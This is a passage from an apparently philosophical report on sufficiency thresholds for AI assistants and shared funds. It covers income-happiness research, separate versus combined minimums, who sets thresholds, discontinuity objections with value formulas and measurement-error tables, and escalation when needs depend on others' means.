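If extra money stopped making people happier above some income, that income would be a natural threshold for a designer to use. In *High Income Improves Evaluation of Life but Not Emotional Well-Being* (2010), Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton analysed more than 450,000 responses to a daily Gallup survey of US residents in 2008 and 2009. People with higher incomes reported better moods for the previous day, but only up to about $75,000 a year, which for a while seemed to be such a threshold. However, people's ratings of their lives,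 on a ladder from 0 to 10, kept rising with income.

Matthew Killingsworth found no plateau in either measure. For *Experienced Well-Being Rises with Income, Even above $75,000 per Year* (2021), he used a phone app to ask 33,391 employed US adults how they felt at random moments, on a continuous scale from very bad to very good, and collected about 1.7 million reports. Average happiness rose roughly in line with the logarithm of income:

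$$\text{happiness} = a + b\,\log_2(\text{income})$$

Each doubling of income goes with the same increase, *b*. Moving from $100,000 to $200,000 therefore adds as much as moving from $50,000 to $100,000, but takes twice as many dollars.

Kahneman and Killingsworth then worked on the disagreement together, with Barbara Mellers as facilitator. In *Income and Emotional Well-Being* (2023), they reanalysed Killingsworth's data and concluded that the Gallup questions had measured unhappiness better than happiness, because most people could easily give the most positive answers. Among the least happy 15 to 20 percent, happiness rose with income up to about $100,000 and then levelled off. Among happier people it kept rising, and in the happiest group it rose faster above that income. They suggested that money may not relieve the miseries that remain at high incomes, such as bereavement and clinical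 depression. The overall association was also small, with median happiness differing by only about five points on a 100-point scale between household incomes of $15,000 and $250,000.

Killingsworth's *Money and Happiness* (2024) extended the comparison to people worth millions or billions of dollars. The gap in life satisfaction between them and middle-income people was nearly three times the gap between middle- and low-income people. All these studies compare different people, so the pattern may partly arise because happier people earn more. Ryan Dwyer and Elizabeth Dunn's *Wealth Redistribution Promotes Happiness* (2022) provides better evidence about cause. It reports an experiment in which 200 people in seven countries received $10,000 each. The money made them happier. The gains were three times as large in lower-income countries, but were still detectable at household incomes of up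 to $123,000.

These results don't show an income at which more money stops helping people in general. They also don't show the sharp drop in usefulness that would make it easy to defend an income threshold against Segall, although mood averages could miss a drop in evictions or untreated illness. The plateau among the unhappiest people comes closest and resembles Benbaji's pain threshold, but it describes one group in one country, and $100,000 is far above any poverty line.

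The findings don't undermine Frankfurt's standard, because it depends on whether people are interested in pursuing more money, not on whether more would make them happier. The surveys asked how people felt and how they rated their lives, not whether they were trying to earn more. A teacher whose mood averages 65 can be content without becoming a banker whose mood averages 67. The findings do bear on whether such contentment is reasonable. Passing up a doubled income might look careless if it would transform a person's life, but it is easy to defend when the difference is a point or two. Still, a designer can't justify stopping by telling users that more money wouldn't make them happier.

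### Separate minimums or one index

In the running example, Bruno has enough if a system merges his three scores into one index, but not if each good has its own minimum.

Axelsen and Nielsen favour separate minimums. They deny that someone with wonderful opportunities for close relationships but a very poor education is as well off as someone with average opportunities for both. They use the same idea to answer Temkin, who imagines an employer rejecting an applicant because of race or religion. The applicant has plenty and will have a fulfilling life anyway, so Temkin thinks this shows that injustice can occur above the threshold. Axelsen and Nielsen reply that the applicant's wealth can't compensate for an attack on his social standing, so he doesn't have enough. The reply is fair in this case, but if every serious wrong to a well-off person counted as a shortfall, the negative thesis would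 be true by definition.

An index respects the trade-offs people choose. A park ranger may accept low pay for an unusually secure job that she loves, but an assistant with a separate income minimum would keep looking for better-paid work for her. Axelsen and Nielsen avoid this by measuring opportunities, so they wouldn't count her as short of income if she could have earned more. A system that measures actual income could let her waive the minimum. Separate minimums still allow exchanges between goods. Bruno has five points of security to spare and is only two short on income, so he might reach all three thresholds by taking a slightly less secure job with better pay.

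Each added minimum makes it harder to meet them all. If 90 percent of users met each minimum, and shortfalls in different goods were unrelated, 73 percent would meet all three in the running example, but only 35 percent would meet ten, one for each capability on Nussbaum's list. Disadvantages tend to cluster in the same people, so the real figures would be higher, but a long list still makes the system less likely ever to stop.

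Separate minimums also leave open which shortfall to address first. Timmer notes that if two people lack different capabilities and the capabilities have no common scale, Nussbaum's view doesn't settle whom to help. *Defending Sufficientarianism* (2017) revises freedom from duress to address this by grouping the capabilities into two bundles, one for basic needs and one for people's fundamental interests in a social setting, and allowing some priority between them. A fund with ten points for Ada would need similar priorities to choose between her income, opportunity and security.

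O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, apply separate minimums directly to AI. They draw on post-growth economics, which rejects growth in national income as a goal for wealthy countries, and they fear that a future AI pursuing endless growth would treat people as resources. They want AI development to replace optimizing with satisficing. They use that term in an unusual sense, to mean meeting several thresholds at once, without letting a surplus in one make up for a shortfall in another and without pushing any single objective to an extreme.

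Their guide is the Doughnut, a diagram by the economist Kate Raworth. Its inner ring is a social foundation, below which people have unmet needs, and its outer ring is an ecological ceiling, above which human activity exceeds planetary boundaries. In their hypothetical scenario, AI improves health, education, energy access and connectivity but worsens employment, equality and social cohesion. It also reduces land conversion and nutrient pollution but adds to climate change and water use. A single index could still rise if the gains were large enough, whereas the Doughnut shows each shortfall and overshoot separately.

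The ceiling limits the damage a system may do while getting people to the threshold. Hickey makes a similar argument about wealth, that a sufficiency threshold and an upper limit support each other. O'Neill and colleagues suggest caps on the energy use of data centres, or "compute budgets", so an assistant might have to stop before its user had enough. A designer would then need a rule for cases where meeting someone's needs would breach the ceiling.

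O'Neill and colleagues mainly describe goals for an economy, not instructions for a personal assistant, and they explicitly say that satisficing is more than ceasing to optimize once everyone has the minimum. Their proposal therefore isn't a stopping rule in this report's sense. They also state that extra income doesn't significantly improve well-being once people have what they need. The happiness studies support only the weaker claim that the improvement is small and takes more and more money.

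### Who sets the level

Letting users set their own thresholds would draw on their knowledge of their own plans, but many poor people could set theirs too low and many rich people too high. This is because desires adapt to circumstances, as the warehouse worker's perhaps have. The assistant's setup screen could make the problem worse, since many people would accept any suggested number.

A developer could set one threshold for everybody, which would prevent poor users from settling for less. But developers have a financial interest in where the threshold is set. A company that charges for each task earns more if it is high, and one that charges a flat subscription saves on computing if it is low. A single threshold would also suit some countries much better than others.

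The remaining option is to let the public set the threshold. *Capabilitarian Sufficiency* reports that the economist Amartya Sen opposes a permanent list of capabilities because it would leave no room for people to learn from public discussion, and that he regards influence over the list as a freedom in itself. Axelsen and Nielsen agree that people should have a say in which capabilities are listed, but don't let individual preferences decide. O'Neill and colleagues want communities to decide what is enough through democratic deliberation. Discussion can correct one person's low expectations when others have seen something better, but it works less well when a whole community has come to expect little. If hardly any women in a district have attended secondary school, its residents may sincerely agree that primary school is enough.

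For a personal assistant, a public body could set a floor and users could choose any higher level. Below the floor, the assistant would keep offering help, and the user could refuse it. If Ada said she was happy with an income score of 20, the assistant could tell her about better wages, as with the sharecropper, and ask again if her circumstances changed. But it shouldn't accept a new job on her behalf.

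A shared fund should apply the floor regardless of what its users say they need, because a person who asks for less leaves more for everyone else. Suppose Ada said 20 was enough and Celia said she needed 95. A fund that used these figures would calculate no income shortfall for Ada and a five-point shortfall for Celia.

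## The sudden change at the threshold

Suppose a legislature has set the income threshold at a level everyone agrees is right. Bruno earns slightly less than that, and his assistant is working hard for him. Then a small pay rise takes him over the threshold, and the assistant stops. A critic can accept the level of the threshold and still ask why such a small change in Bruno's income should make such a large difference to the help he gets.

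Timmer separates this objection from the one about the level and quotes two versions of it. Richard Arneson states a general principle of continuity, that a small change in what matters morally should not produce a large change in what we ought to do. Casal finds it strange that people could "suddenly plummet" from absolute priority to none at all just by reaching the threshold.

*Sufficiency or Priority?* presents the problem by comparing two people, one at 99 and the other at 180, when the threshold is 100. Under the theory, the person at 99 has a strong claim to priority but loses it after gaining a single point, even though the other person is still 80 points ahead.

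The objection does not apply to goods that people either have or lack, such as the right to vote. Knight grants that his comparisons between 99 and 100 would fail if all the capabilities people need were like that, but he points out that the main ones in the literature come in degrees, including life, which we measure in years. Income and security also come in degrees. The objection would also not apply if people's needs were completely satisfied at the threshold, since an assistant would have nothing more to offer above it, but the research on income and happiness found no such point for money.

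### Four ways to value one person's means

How well the objection works against a system depends on how the system converts a person's score into value. Let $x$ be the score, 100 the threshold, and $V(x)$ the value the system assigns to a person having that score. The four formulas below all give 0 at a score of 0 and 100 at the threshold, so they are easy to compare.

A step runs flat along the bottom of the graph, leaps at the threshold, and is flat again afterwards:

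$$V(x)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } x<100\\ 100 & \text{if } x\ge 100\end{cases}$$

This is the headcount rule for a population of one, and the value itself jumps at the threshold. It can also make a system reckless. If the threshold is 100 and the user is at 90, doing nothing scores 0, while a coin toss that takes the user to either 100 or 0 scores 50 on average. The system would therefore risk everything the user has on the toss.

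A capped line climbs steadily to the threshold and then runs level:

$$V(x)=\min(x,100)$$

Value no longer jumps at the threshold, but marginal value (the value of one more point) drops from 1 to 0. This is the simplest formula for a stopping rule.

A kinked line climbs in the same way but continues above the threshold on a gentler slope, here a fifth as steep:

$$V(x)=\min(x,100)+0.2\max(0,\,x-100)$$

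Again only marginal value jumps, this time from 1 to 0.2. Casal's complaint is about the extreme version, lexical priority.

A curve can start steeply and flatten out so that it is level just as it meets the threshold:

$$V(x)=\begin{cases}100-\dfrac{(100-x)^2}{100} & \text{if } x<100\\ 100 & \text{if } x\ge 100\end{cases}$$

Under this formula, the marginal value of a point is $2(1-x/100)$ below the threshold, so a point is worth about 2 to someone with nothing, 1 to someone halfway to the threshold, and almost nothing to someone who nearly has enough. Neither value nor marginal value jumps at the threshold. Maximizing this formula is the same as minimizing the square of the person's shortfall.

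| Value of one more point | At 99 | At 100 | At 101 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Step | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Capped line | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Kinked line | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Curve | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |

A system using the step would work extremely hard for a user at 99 but do nothing more for one at 100 or 101. It would also work hard to stop a user at 100 from losing a point, but wouldn't react if a user at 101 lost one. With the capped line, the system works normally at 99 and stops at 100. With the kinked line, it works at 99 and continues at 100 and 101 if the next point takes little enough effort. With the curve, it has almost stopped by 99, and the user would barely notice the threshold.

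### When the score is wrong

An assistant will rarely know its user's exact score, because income varies from month to month and any score for security is partly a forecast. Suppose its readings are right on average, with normally distributed errors and a standard error of 5, and it stops if a reading is 100 or more. If a user's true score is 99, the assistant will wrongly stop 42 percent of the time. The table shows the loss from a wrong stop, assuming the assistant could otherwise have brought the user up to the threshold with negligible effort.

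| True score | Chance of a reading of 100 or more | Loss, step | Loss, capped line | Loss, kinked line | Loss, curve |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 99 | 42% | 100 | 1 | up to 0.8 | 0.01 |
| 95 | 16% | 100 | 5 | up to 4 | 0.25 |
| 90 | 2% | 100 | 10 | up to 8 | 1 |

A system that follows the kinked line doesn't stop at 100, but a wrong reading makes it value each missing point at 0.2 instead of 1. If getting a point takes effort worth 0.5, the system wrongly declines and the net loss is 0.5. The loss can approach but not exceed 0.8, and there is no loss when the effort is negligible.

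The average loss for a user at 99, found by multiplying each loss by its probability, is 42 with the step, 0.42 with the capped line, at most 0.34 with the kinked line, and about 0.004 with the curve. Measurement error is therefore a serious problem if value itself jumps at the threshold, but a minor one if only marginal value does. Which case applies depends on what the points buy. If a tenant one point short of the rent will be evicted, the step is the right description and stopping too early is a disaster. If being one point short means a slightly smaller pension, the capped line is closer to the truth.

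It also matters whether the system can resume helping after it stops. Suppose it checks a user's score every month, with independent errors, and stops permanently the first time a reading is high enough. A user at 99 has an 81 percent chance of losing the system's help within three months. A single check would almost never misjudge a user at 90, but even that user has a 24 percent chance of losing help within a year. A designer can prevent most of this by making every stop reversible and averaging several readings. Averaging four independent readings halves the standard error, to 2.5. This reduces the chance of a wrong stop from 16 to 2 percent for a user at 95, but only from 42 to 34 percent for a user at 99, who is much closer to the threshold.

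### The benefit of the doubt

A margin does more for users close to the line. If the system stops only at a reading of 108 or higher, the chance of wrongly stopping for a user who is really at 99 falls to about 4 percent. But the system will also often continue when it could have stopped. A user who is really at 103 will get a reading below 108 on 84 percent of checks.

The right margin depends on how much effort the extra work takes. Suppose the system has no other evidence about its user and values means by the capped line. The expected value of a small gain, per point, is then the probability that the user is still below 100. That probability is 0.84 at a reading of 95, 0.50 at 100, 0.16 at 105 and 0.02 at 110. If the effort of gaining a point is valued at 0.05, the system should continue until a reading of about 108. With the step, it should continue until about 116, because stopping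 while the user is still below 100 loses much more value.

These probabilities fall smoothly, although the capped line has a sharp corner. A system that accounts for its own uncertainty could therefore reduce its effort gradually as the readings rise. This answers part of the practical complaint but not Arneson's objection. His principle concerns what a person's true position gives us reason to do, and on the capped line those reasons still end abruptly at 100.

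Timmer's presumption that doubtful cases lie below the threshold is a similar margin. *Thresholds in Distributive Justice* also suggests putting the burden of proof on anyone who claims that a person is above the threshold, or leaving doubtful cases to the discretion of decision-makers. Timmer had in mind vague thresholds, where nobody can say whether 98 is enough. With measurement error, the threshold may be exact while the user's position is uncertain. More payslips or bank statements can reduce that uncertainty, but they can't settle whether 98 is enough when the threshold is vague. A burden of proof therefore works better against measurement error, since the system can look for the proof. For example, it might have to be 95 percent confident that its user has enough before it stops.

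For a personal assistant, giving the user the benefit of the doubt usually takes a little computing. A shared fund calls for more care, because ten points given to someone measured at 105, who very probably has enough, are ten points that don't go to Ada, who is certainly short.

### Does every theory have jumps?

Timmer's main reply to the objection is that many theories without thresholds also produce sudden changes, because they too give some benefits priority over others. Rawls, for example, gives basic liberties lexical priority over fair opportunity. Once a person's liberties are secure, that person can drop from having absolute priority to having none, and may even lose opportunities so that other people can get their liberties. If Rawlsians can accept this, it is hard for them to object to a similar change in sufficientarianism.

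According to Timmer, a theory can avoid this problem only if it measures a single good with a single component, or several goods that nobody can compare. He thinks few theories do this and that those few are unattractive, since most people care about several things and need some rule for trading them off.

The comparison with Rawls is fair, but philosophers have criticised Rawls for this feature, so sharing it is not much of a defence. The wider claim is wrong, because a rule for trade-offs doesn't have to produce a jump. A theory could count a point of security as worth two points of income at every level, and a person who gained security would never suddenly lose priority. The jump comes from giving one kind of benefit absolute priority, or from changing its weight at a particular level. Even on Timmer's own account, prioritarianism about well-being avoids the jump, provided that well-being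 is a single thing. One common version values a well-being score at its square root, so the weight of a further point falls by only about 1 percent between 99 and 101. Prioritarians are among the main critics of thresholds, so a reply that doesn't apply to their view is a weak defence.

A better reply in the same spirit is that Arneson's principle is too strong if it is about actions. Suppose a doctor has one dose of a drug that would give one patient 51 units of benefit and another 50. If the first patient's benefit were 49, the doctor should give the dose to the second patient instead. This small change reverses what the doctor ought to do, as even a utilitarian must accept. The reversal is harmless because the two options are almost equally good. The principle is more plausible if it is about the strength of reasons, which should not change greatly when the facts barely do. But then it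 still counts against the capped line, where the reason to provide another point has full strength just below 100 and none above it.

Benbaji accepts that reasons can change suddenly at a threshold and argues that some of these jumps, such as the one at his personhood threshold, reflect real differences. A patient who drops below it may lose very few points but still undergo a significant change in kind. He thinks philosophers overlook this because they assume that the precise number must explain everything the vaguer description does. However, he concedes in a note that the boundary of personhood is very broad, so crossing it may take a large change. Eviction is a sharper boundary for a system that scores income, but the income at which people lose their homes depends on their rent, savings and landlord, so a single threshold for all users would put the jump in the wrong place for most.

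A later paper tries to make the jump smaller by using two thresholds. Timmer (2022), in *Weighted sufficientarianisms*, gives people below the lower threshold only weighted priority over people between the two, and absolute priority only over people above the upper one. With lines at 25 and 85, Ada, at 20, would have an absolute claim against Celia, at 90, but only a stronger claim than Bruno, at 48. A person who climbs past 25 therefore doesn't lose an absolute claim against the people just above. The absolute claim against Celia still vanishes at 25, however, and the scheme can also rank options in a circle. Suppose a point is worth 100 below the lower line, 10 between the lines and 1 above the upper line, and a fund can pay for one of three things:

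- A raises Ada by 2 points, worth 200.
- B raises 30 people at Bruno's level by 1 point each, worth 300.
- C raises 400 people at Celia's level by 1 point each, worth 400.

C beats B and B beats A on weight, but A beats C by absolute priority, so whichever option the fund chooses, another ranks above it. The designer could have the fund discard C whenever A is available. The fund would then choose B when all three options are available and C if A were withdrawn, even though withdrawing A makes neither B nor C better or worse.

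### A threshold without a jump

Benbaji removes the jump by having priority shrink as people approach the threshold and reach zero there. On this view, which he calls weak sufficientarianism, larger benefits and benefits to more people still matter more at every level. The view is consistent with Arneson's continuity principle. Its defenders can also raise the threshold to answer critics without the trouble this caused for Crisp, because people just below the threshold have hardly any priority.

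But under weak sufficientarianism, only the *extra* weight falls to zero at the threshold. The ordinary reason to benefit people continues above it, so the view doesn't give a stopping rule. If the extra weight is $2(1-x/100)$ and the ordinary weight is 1, a further point is worth 2 to someone at 50, 1.02 to someone at 99, and 1 to someone at 101 or 500. An assistant that followed this formula would keep benefiting people indefinitely. The curve described earlier does fall to zero, because it leaves out the ordinary weight. Benbaji doesn't suggest leaving it out, and a designer who does so needs a separate argument for stopping, which the negative thesis didn't provide either.

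The smooth version is probably no longer sufficientarian. Benbaji himself calls it a version of the weighted priority view in which priority runs out before a person reaches perfection instead of at perfection. If the threshold moves up to perfection, the difference disappears.

Other definitions differ on whether a sufficiency view needs a sudden change at the threshold. Vandamme reports that Shields distinguishes sufficiency from priority by a sudden change, at the threshold, in how quickly the weight of our reasons changes. The curve passes this test because its weight falls by 0.02 per point up to 100 and then stops falling. A curve with the weight $3(1-x/100)^2$ fails because its rate of decline gradually reaches zero at 100, though nobody watching an assistant would see a break in either case. Timmer's definition also includes this smooth curve, which gives benefits below the threshold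 more weight than benefits above it.

Timmer also makes an argument on the other side. If having enough is valuable in itself, he says, it must be better in at least one respect when one more person has it. He gives an example with a threshold of 10, in which two people could have 9 and 8, 10 and 7, or 10 and 1. A sufficientarian can prefer the second distribution to the first, because one more person has enough, and still prefer the first to the third, because the other person loses too much. Adding a bonus of between 0 and 6 to the total for each person who has enough produces this ranking. The bonus creates a small step in value at the threshold, which the smooth version doesn't allow.

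This seems to be the right test, because the positive thesis is that it is especially important for people to reach the threshold. On the curve, the last point before the threshold is worth less than any earlier point. The threshold marks where the system stops trying to benefit a person, and reaching it has no special importance, so "prioritarianism with an end point" is the more accurate name.

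The difference also affects where an assistant stops. If each point takes effort worth 0.1, an assistant using the curve will stop at 95, where another point is worth only 0.1. If each point takes effort worth 0.5, it will stop at 75. An assistant using the capped line will stop at exactly 100 in both cases, because every point below 100 is worth 1. To get users to 100 with the curve when each point takes effort worth 0.1, the designer would have to put the curve's end point at about 105 and adjust it whenever the effort per point changed.

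## Thresholds that rise when other people gain

A designer may set Bruno's income threshold at 50 and find a few years later that 50 no longer gets him what it used to, because the people he competes with for flats and jobs now have more. His assistant would have to start working again, and once he caught up, his competitors' assistants might have to as well. A stopping rule was attractive partly because it might end contests like this, in which every assistant keeps improving its user's job applications but the applicants' ranking stays the same. Whether it does depends on how far each person's threshold rises when others gain.

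### Needing more because others have more

Frankfurt thought people can usually work out how much is enough for them without looking at anyone else. But he conceded that someone who cares about competitive advantage can't say how much is enough without knowing what rivals have.

Mulligan illustrates the usual case with Sophie, who wants a certain amount of some good, gets it, and is content until she learns that Bill has more. Mulligan sees no reason for her to mind, since she has what she wanted and Bill, whose plans may require more, could still be dissatisfied. That seems right if the good is a garden. But if it is coaching for a scholarship that only one of them can win, Bill's extra coaching makes hers less useful, even if she doesn't care about outdoing him.

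Economist Amartya Sen (1983) makes the same point in *Poor, Relatively Speaking* with the example of an uncrowded beach. A person may have to know about the beach when others don't in order to enjoy it. That person wants a quiet beach, not an advantage over other people, but needs the advantage to get the quiet beach.

Sen mainly argues that the means needed for a fixed capability can rise with other people's wealth. Adam Smith had observed that any respectable person in eighteenth-century England would be ashamed to appear in public without leather shoes. The Greeks and Romans lived comfortably without linen, but by Smith's time a day labourer in most of Europe would have been ashamed to go out without a linen shirt. The capability to appear in public without shame is the same in each case, but the clothes it requires have changed. Sen concludes that poverty is absolute in terms of capabilities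 but often relative in terms of commodities.

Some of his examples have nothing to do with shame. Where most families own cars, public transport may be bad, leaving a family without a car worse off than it would be in a poorer society. Even if Bruno doesn't care what his neighbours drive, he may be unable to get to work because the bus no longer runs.

A system that scored people on capabilities could therefore keep its thresholds fixed, although it would have to supply more income for people to reach them. A means-based system has to raise the income threshold itself, by an amount that depends on the need. Sen thinks that the commodities people need for nutrition vary fairly little between rich and poor communities, but that those they need for self-respect or for taking part in community life vary enormously.

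### A simple model of escalation

The following model is an illustration with invented numbers. Each person needs

$$\text{need}_i = a + b\,\bar{x}_{-i}$$

where $\bar{x}_{-i}$ is the average means of everyone else. The constant $a$ is what a person would need if the others had nothing, and $b$ is how much the need rises for each point that the others gain on average. In every round, each assistant tops its user up to the current need and then stops until other people's gains have raised it. Suppose $a$ is 20 and everyone starts with 20.

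| Value of $b$ | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 10 | Settles at |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 30 | 35 | 37.5 | 40.0 | 40 |
| 0.9 | 38 | 54.2 | 68.8 | 137.2 | 200 |
| 1 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 220 | Never |
| 1.1 | 42 | 66.2 | 92.8 | 370.6 | Never |

The process settles when everyone is at the level $x = a+bx$, which gives $x = a/(1-b)$. With $b=0.5$, everyone comes within a point of that level in five rounds, but with $b=0.9$ it takes 50. At $b=1$, each person needs 20 points more than the average of the others, and they can't all have that at once.

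A race that would settle at 200 may also not end in practice. If there is only enough for everyone to have 150, the assistants run out of means to acquire while all their users are still below their thresholds.

People who start with more raise the threshold for everyone else. In the running example, Ada has an income score of 20, Bruno has 48 and Celia has 90. If the formula with $b=0.5$ replaces the fixed threshold of 50, Bruno needs 47.5, so he has enough, but Ada needs 54.5. Once Ada's assistant has raised her to that level, Bruno needs 56.1, and his assistant has to resume helping him. Ada and Bruno settle at 56.7 instead of 40 because Celia has 90. Celia needs only 48.3, so her assistant does nothing.

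If Celia's income rose to 190, Ada and Bruno would each need 90. Every three points she gains raise what each of them needs by one. So her assistant helps Ada and Bruno by stopping, even though it has no points to give them. *Priority and Position* concludes more generally that anyone who attaches intrinsic importance to people's absolute well-being has a reason to equalize shares of positional goods. This reasoning doesn't require a belief that equality matters in itself, and a sufficientarian could accept it wherever Celia's gains push Ada below the line.

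### Standards based on rank

Now suppose that having enough means being in the top half. Among ten people, only five can then have enough, no matter how much they all have. A driving test can pass every candidate who drives well enough, but a scholarship for the best five candidates excludes the rest however well they do.

A stopping rule does slow this kind of race. Imagine four job applicants whose applications score 40, 50, 60 and 70, and an employer who will interview two of them. The top two applicants' assistants have stopped. The assistant for the applicant at 40 raises that score to 61, just enough for second place, and the assistant for the applicant at 50 then raises that one to 62. The applicant at 60 now has no interview, so their assistant starts work again. Two applicants are always left out, so the score needed for an interview keeps rising, but only by about a point at a time,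 whereas maximizing assistants would raise it as fast as they could.

No setting of the assistants' thresholds gets all four users an interview. The employer could do so by interviewing everyone who scores at least 40. Alternatively, the assistants could aim for something all four users can have, such as an application that describes the user's experience accurately and completely.

### Poverty lines that everyone can clear

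A relative threshold doesn't have to set people against each other like this. The European Union's statistical office counts people as at risk of poverty if their disposable income is below 60 percent of the national median (Cyprus Mail, 2026). Suppose five people have incomes of 10, 16, 30, 40 and 90. The median is 30, so the line is 18. Raising the two poorest people to 18 doesn't change the median or the line, so everyone is now at or above the line and the assistants can stop after one round.

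Sen points out that the number of people below the poverty line can in principle be zero, which is impossible if "poor" simply means the bottom tenth. No EU country has come close to zero. According to Eurostat's *At-risk-of-poverty rate in the EU remains broadly stable*, 72.4 million people, or 16.3 percent of the EU population, were below the line in the 2025 survey, which used incomes from 2024. The Cyprus Mail gives the lowest national rate as 9.6 percent, in the Czech Republic.

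Sen objects that a purely relative line can miss misery that everyone shares. If all five incomes were halved after the top-up, the poorest two would have 9, the line would also fall to 9, and their assistants would detect no shortfall even if 9 didn't buy enough food. His example is the Dutch "hunger winter" of 1944–45, when people suddenly became much poorer but their needs did not shrink at the same time. A designer could account for shared misery by using the higher of the relative line and a fixed floor, and for needs that don't shrink as suddenly as incomes by letting the line fall more slowly than it rises.

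Tying the threshold to a government's benefit rules would cause a different problem. Researchers in Britain often used the official benefit scale as a poverty line, and Sen objected that more generous benefits then made poverty appear to increase. Statistics Poland's *Rates of economic poverty risk in Poland in 2025* (2026) reports that after Poland raised the income limits for social assistance, the share of people below them rose from 2.6 to 8.1 percent, while extreme poverty barely changed, from 5.2 to 5.3 percent. Statistics Poland warns readers to treat the share below the limits as a measure of how many people assistance might cover. An assistant that used those limits as its threshold would have resumed work for many users who were no poorer than before. That would be welcome if the old limits were too low, but the change in the limits isn't evidence that they were.

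Official poverty lines tend to be higher in richer countries. The World Bank's *Measuring Poverty* describes three global lines, each based on the median national poverty line in one income group. They are now $3.00 a day for low-income countries, $4.20 for lower-middle-income countries and $8.30 for upper-middle-income countries. This fits Sen's account, but governments also consider what they can afford when they choose their lines, so the figures are only rough evidence of how much people's needs rise as their country gets richer.

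The threshold also depends on whose incomes are compared. Peacock (2017) argues in *An Embarrassment of Riches and a Surplus of Shame* that Sen's view allows for an "affluent poor", people who are well off by most standards but poor within the community they are compared with. If an AI company compared Bruno with its other subscribers, and most of them were lawyers and bankers, his assistant might aim for an income that few people in his country have. Comparing his income with the national median would usually be safer.

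### Income, opportunity and security

The income a person needs depends on other people's means much more for some goods than for others. Ada's need for food hardly changes when Celia gets a raise, so $b$ is close to 0 for that part of her budget. Clothes for an interview or a phone that runs the apps her employer uses might have an intermediate $b$. Housing can have a higher $b$, because the supply of homes in one place is often nearly fixed. *Educational Equality versus Educational Adequacy* (Brighouse and Swift 2009) mentions wealthy Londoners who buy second homes in rural Wales and drive up prices until local children can't afford to stay in the communities where they grew up. If Bruno needs to outbid someone for a house, the last part of his income threshold depends on his rank among the buyers.

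In most cases, an income threshold should therefore rise by less than other people's incomes, and the race for income should end. It may end at much higher incomes in a city where everyone is bidding for homes on the same few streets.

Opportunity is closer to a contest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Equality of Educational Opportunity* describes parents who pay for tutoring, extracurricular activities and admissions coaching, which can put applicants who lack this help at a significant disadvantage. If Ada's opportunity score measures her chance of getting into a selective university, her assistant competes with other applicants' assistants for a fixed number of places. The score could instead measure whether she has the skills to do a job, or how many decent jobs are open to someone like her. Other people's gains affect those measures less, especially when employers have more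 vacancies than applicants.

Security is usually the least competitive of the three. Ada's savings cover a boiler repair just as well when Celia has savings too, and Ada is safer if Celia is vaccinated. There are exceptions, such as job security under an employer who dismisses the lowest-ranked tenth of the staff every year.

Health may be a more important exception. Deveaux (2017), in *Re-evaluating Sufficientarianism in Light of Evidence of Inequality's Harms*, discusses the Whitehall studies of British civil servants, all of them well above the poverty line. In the first study, which began in 1967 and followed more than 18,000 people, the rate of heart disease was three times as high among men in the lower ranks as among men at the top. Smoking, obesity and other lifestyle factors accounted for only about a third of the variance in deaths from heart disease. The researchers attributed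 the rest to stress and a weaker sense of control.

If low rank itself makes people ill, no threshold can protect everyone, because somebody always has the lowest rank. But a later Finnish study that Deveaux cites found that unpredictable work mattered more than a lack of autonomy. An employer can give every worker a predictable schedule. These studies didn't assign people to jobs at random, so they can't show which explanation is right. If unpredictability is the cause, job security would again be a good that everyone can have enough of.

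### Adequate schooling and equal schooling

Schooling is a good test of whether enough opportunity can be defined without regard to what others get. Learning to read is valuable however well one's classmates read. But Anderson (2007) acknowledges in *Fair Opportunity in Education* that education also has positional features, so one person's academic gain worsens another's prospects in the competition for rewarding careers.

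Anderson and the philosopher Debra Satz nevertheless defend an adequacy standard, under which justice requires a sufficient education for every child, not an equal one. Anderson sets the threshold at schooling that would let a student complete a serious four-year college degree, and she would allow parents to buy more. Brighouse and Swift reply that justice requires both adequacy and equality. A child with an adequate education still lacks a fair chance of getting into an elite university if other children receive a much better one.

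*Transcending Equality versus Adequacy* (Weishart, 2014) shows that both defenders of adequacy allow for this objection. Satz observes that most American colleges admit almost any high school graduate who applies, but she accepts that education is probably positional at the upper end. Her threshold depends on what others have, and she says that everyone needs "a reasonably high proportion" of that. In *Equality, Adequacy, and Educational Policy* (2008), Satz also holds that schools that completely separate poor and minority children from wealthier ones can't be adequate for a democratic society, however good the teaching.

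Anderson would change the contest by having selective colleges discount the advantages of better-than-adequate schooling and give weight to integrating students from different backgrounds. In the model's terms, Satz accepts a $b$ between 0 and 1, while Anderson tries to reduce $b$. Anderson's proposal would do more to end a tutoring race, because extra tutoring would help applicants less, but Weishart doubts that it is politically feasible and thinks parts of it are constitutionally questionable in the United States.

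Equality fits the same formula, with $a=0$ and $b=1$, if each child needs as much as the average of the others. Everyone can meet that standard, but if assistants only add to what children have, everyone meets it only when all the children have at least as much as the one who started with most. If that child's parents keep buying more, everyone else's threshold eventually rises by the same amount. A threshold set as a proportion, like Satz's, rises by less.

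American courts have found it just as hard to define adequate schooling without comparison. Weishart reports that the Alabama court defined it to include enough skill to compete favourably with other students, and that a Texas court warned that what the legislature now regards as a supplement might later become necessary.

So an assistant can teach Ada to read a contract or do the arithmetic for an accounting course, and tell when she has learned enough, without considering what anyone else knows. But if she asks it to prepare her for a competitive entrance exam, which is the kind of case Frankfurt conceded, it must know something about the other candidates before it can say how much preparation is enough.

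### Ending a race or slowing it

Whether the race ends also depends on who follows the rule. Suppose that in a large population one person in ten has an assistant that maximizes their means without limit, while everyone else's assistant tops its user up by the formula with $a=20$ and $b=0.5$. When the people with maximizing assistants average 40, everyone else needs 40. When they average 260, everyone else needs 60, and at 480, everyone else needs 80. Everyone else's threshold keeps rising by one-eleventh of any increase in that average. With $b=0.9$, it rises by nearly half of the increase.

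With a fixed threshold, Bruno would no longer have to keep up with other people's gains, but he would lose whatever his income could no longer buy. A moving threshold protects what his income buys but slightly raises what everyone else needs. For food or a cash reserve, the fixed threshold is probably better, since people lose hardly any buying power. For rent in a crowded city, the threshold should move, and the designer should expect the assistant to start work again from time to time.

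Stopping at enough ends the race if nearly everyone's assistant follows the rule, $b$ is below 1, and there are enough resources to reach the level where the process settles. Otherwise it can still save a great deal of effort, because assistants stop working whenever their users are at the threshold. In contests over a fixed number of places, the rule can only slow the race. If an employer chose interviewees by lot from the qualified applicants, that would do more to stop their assistants from polishing applications than any threshold inside the assistants.
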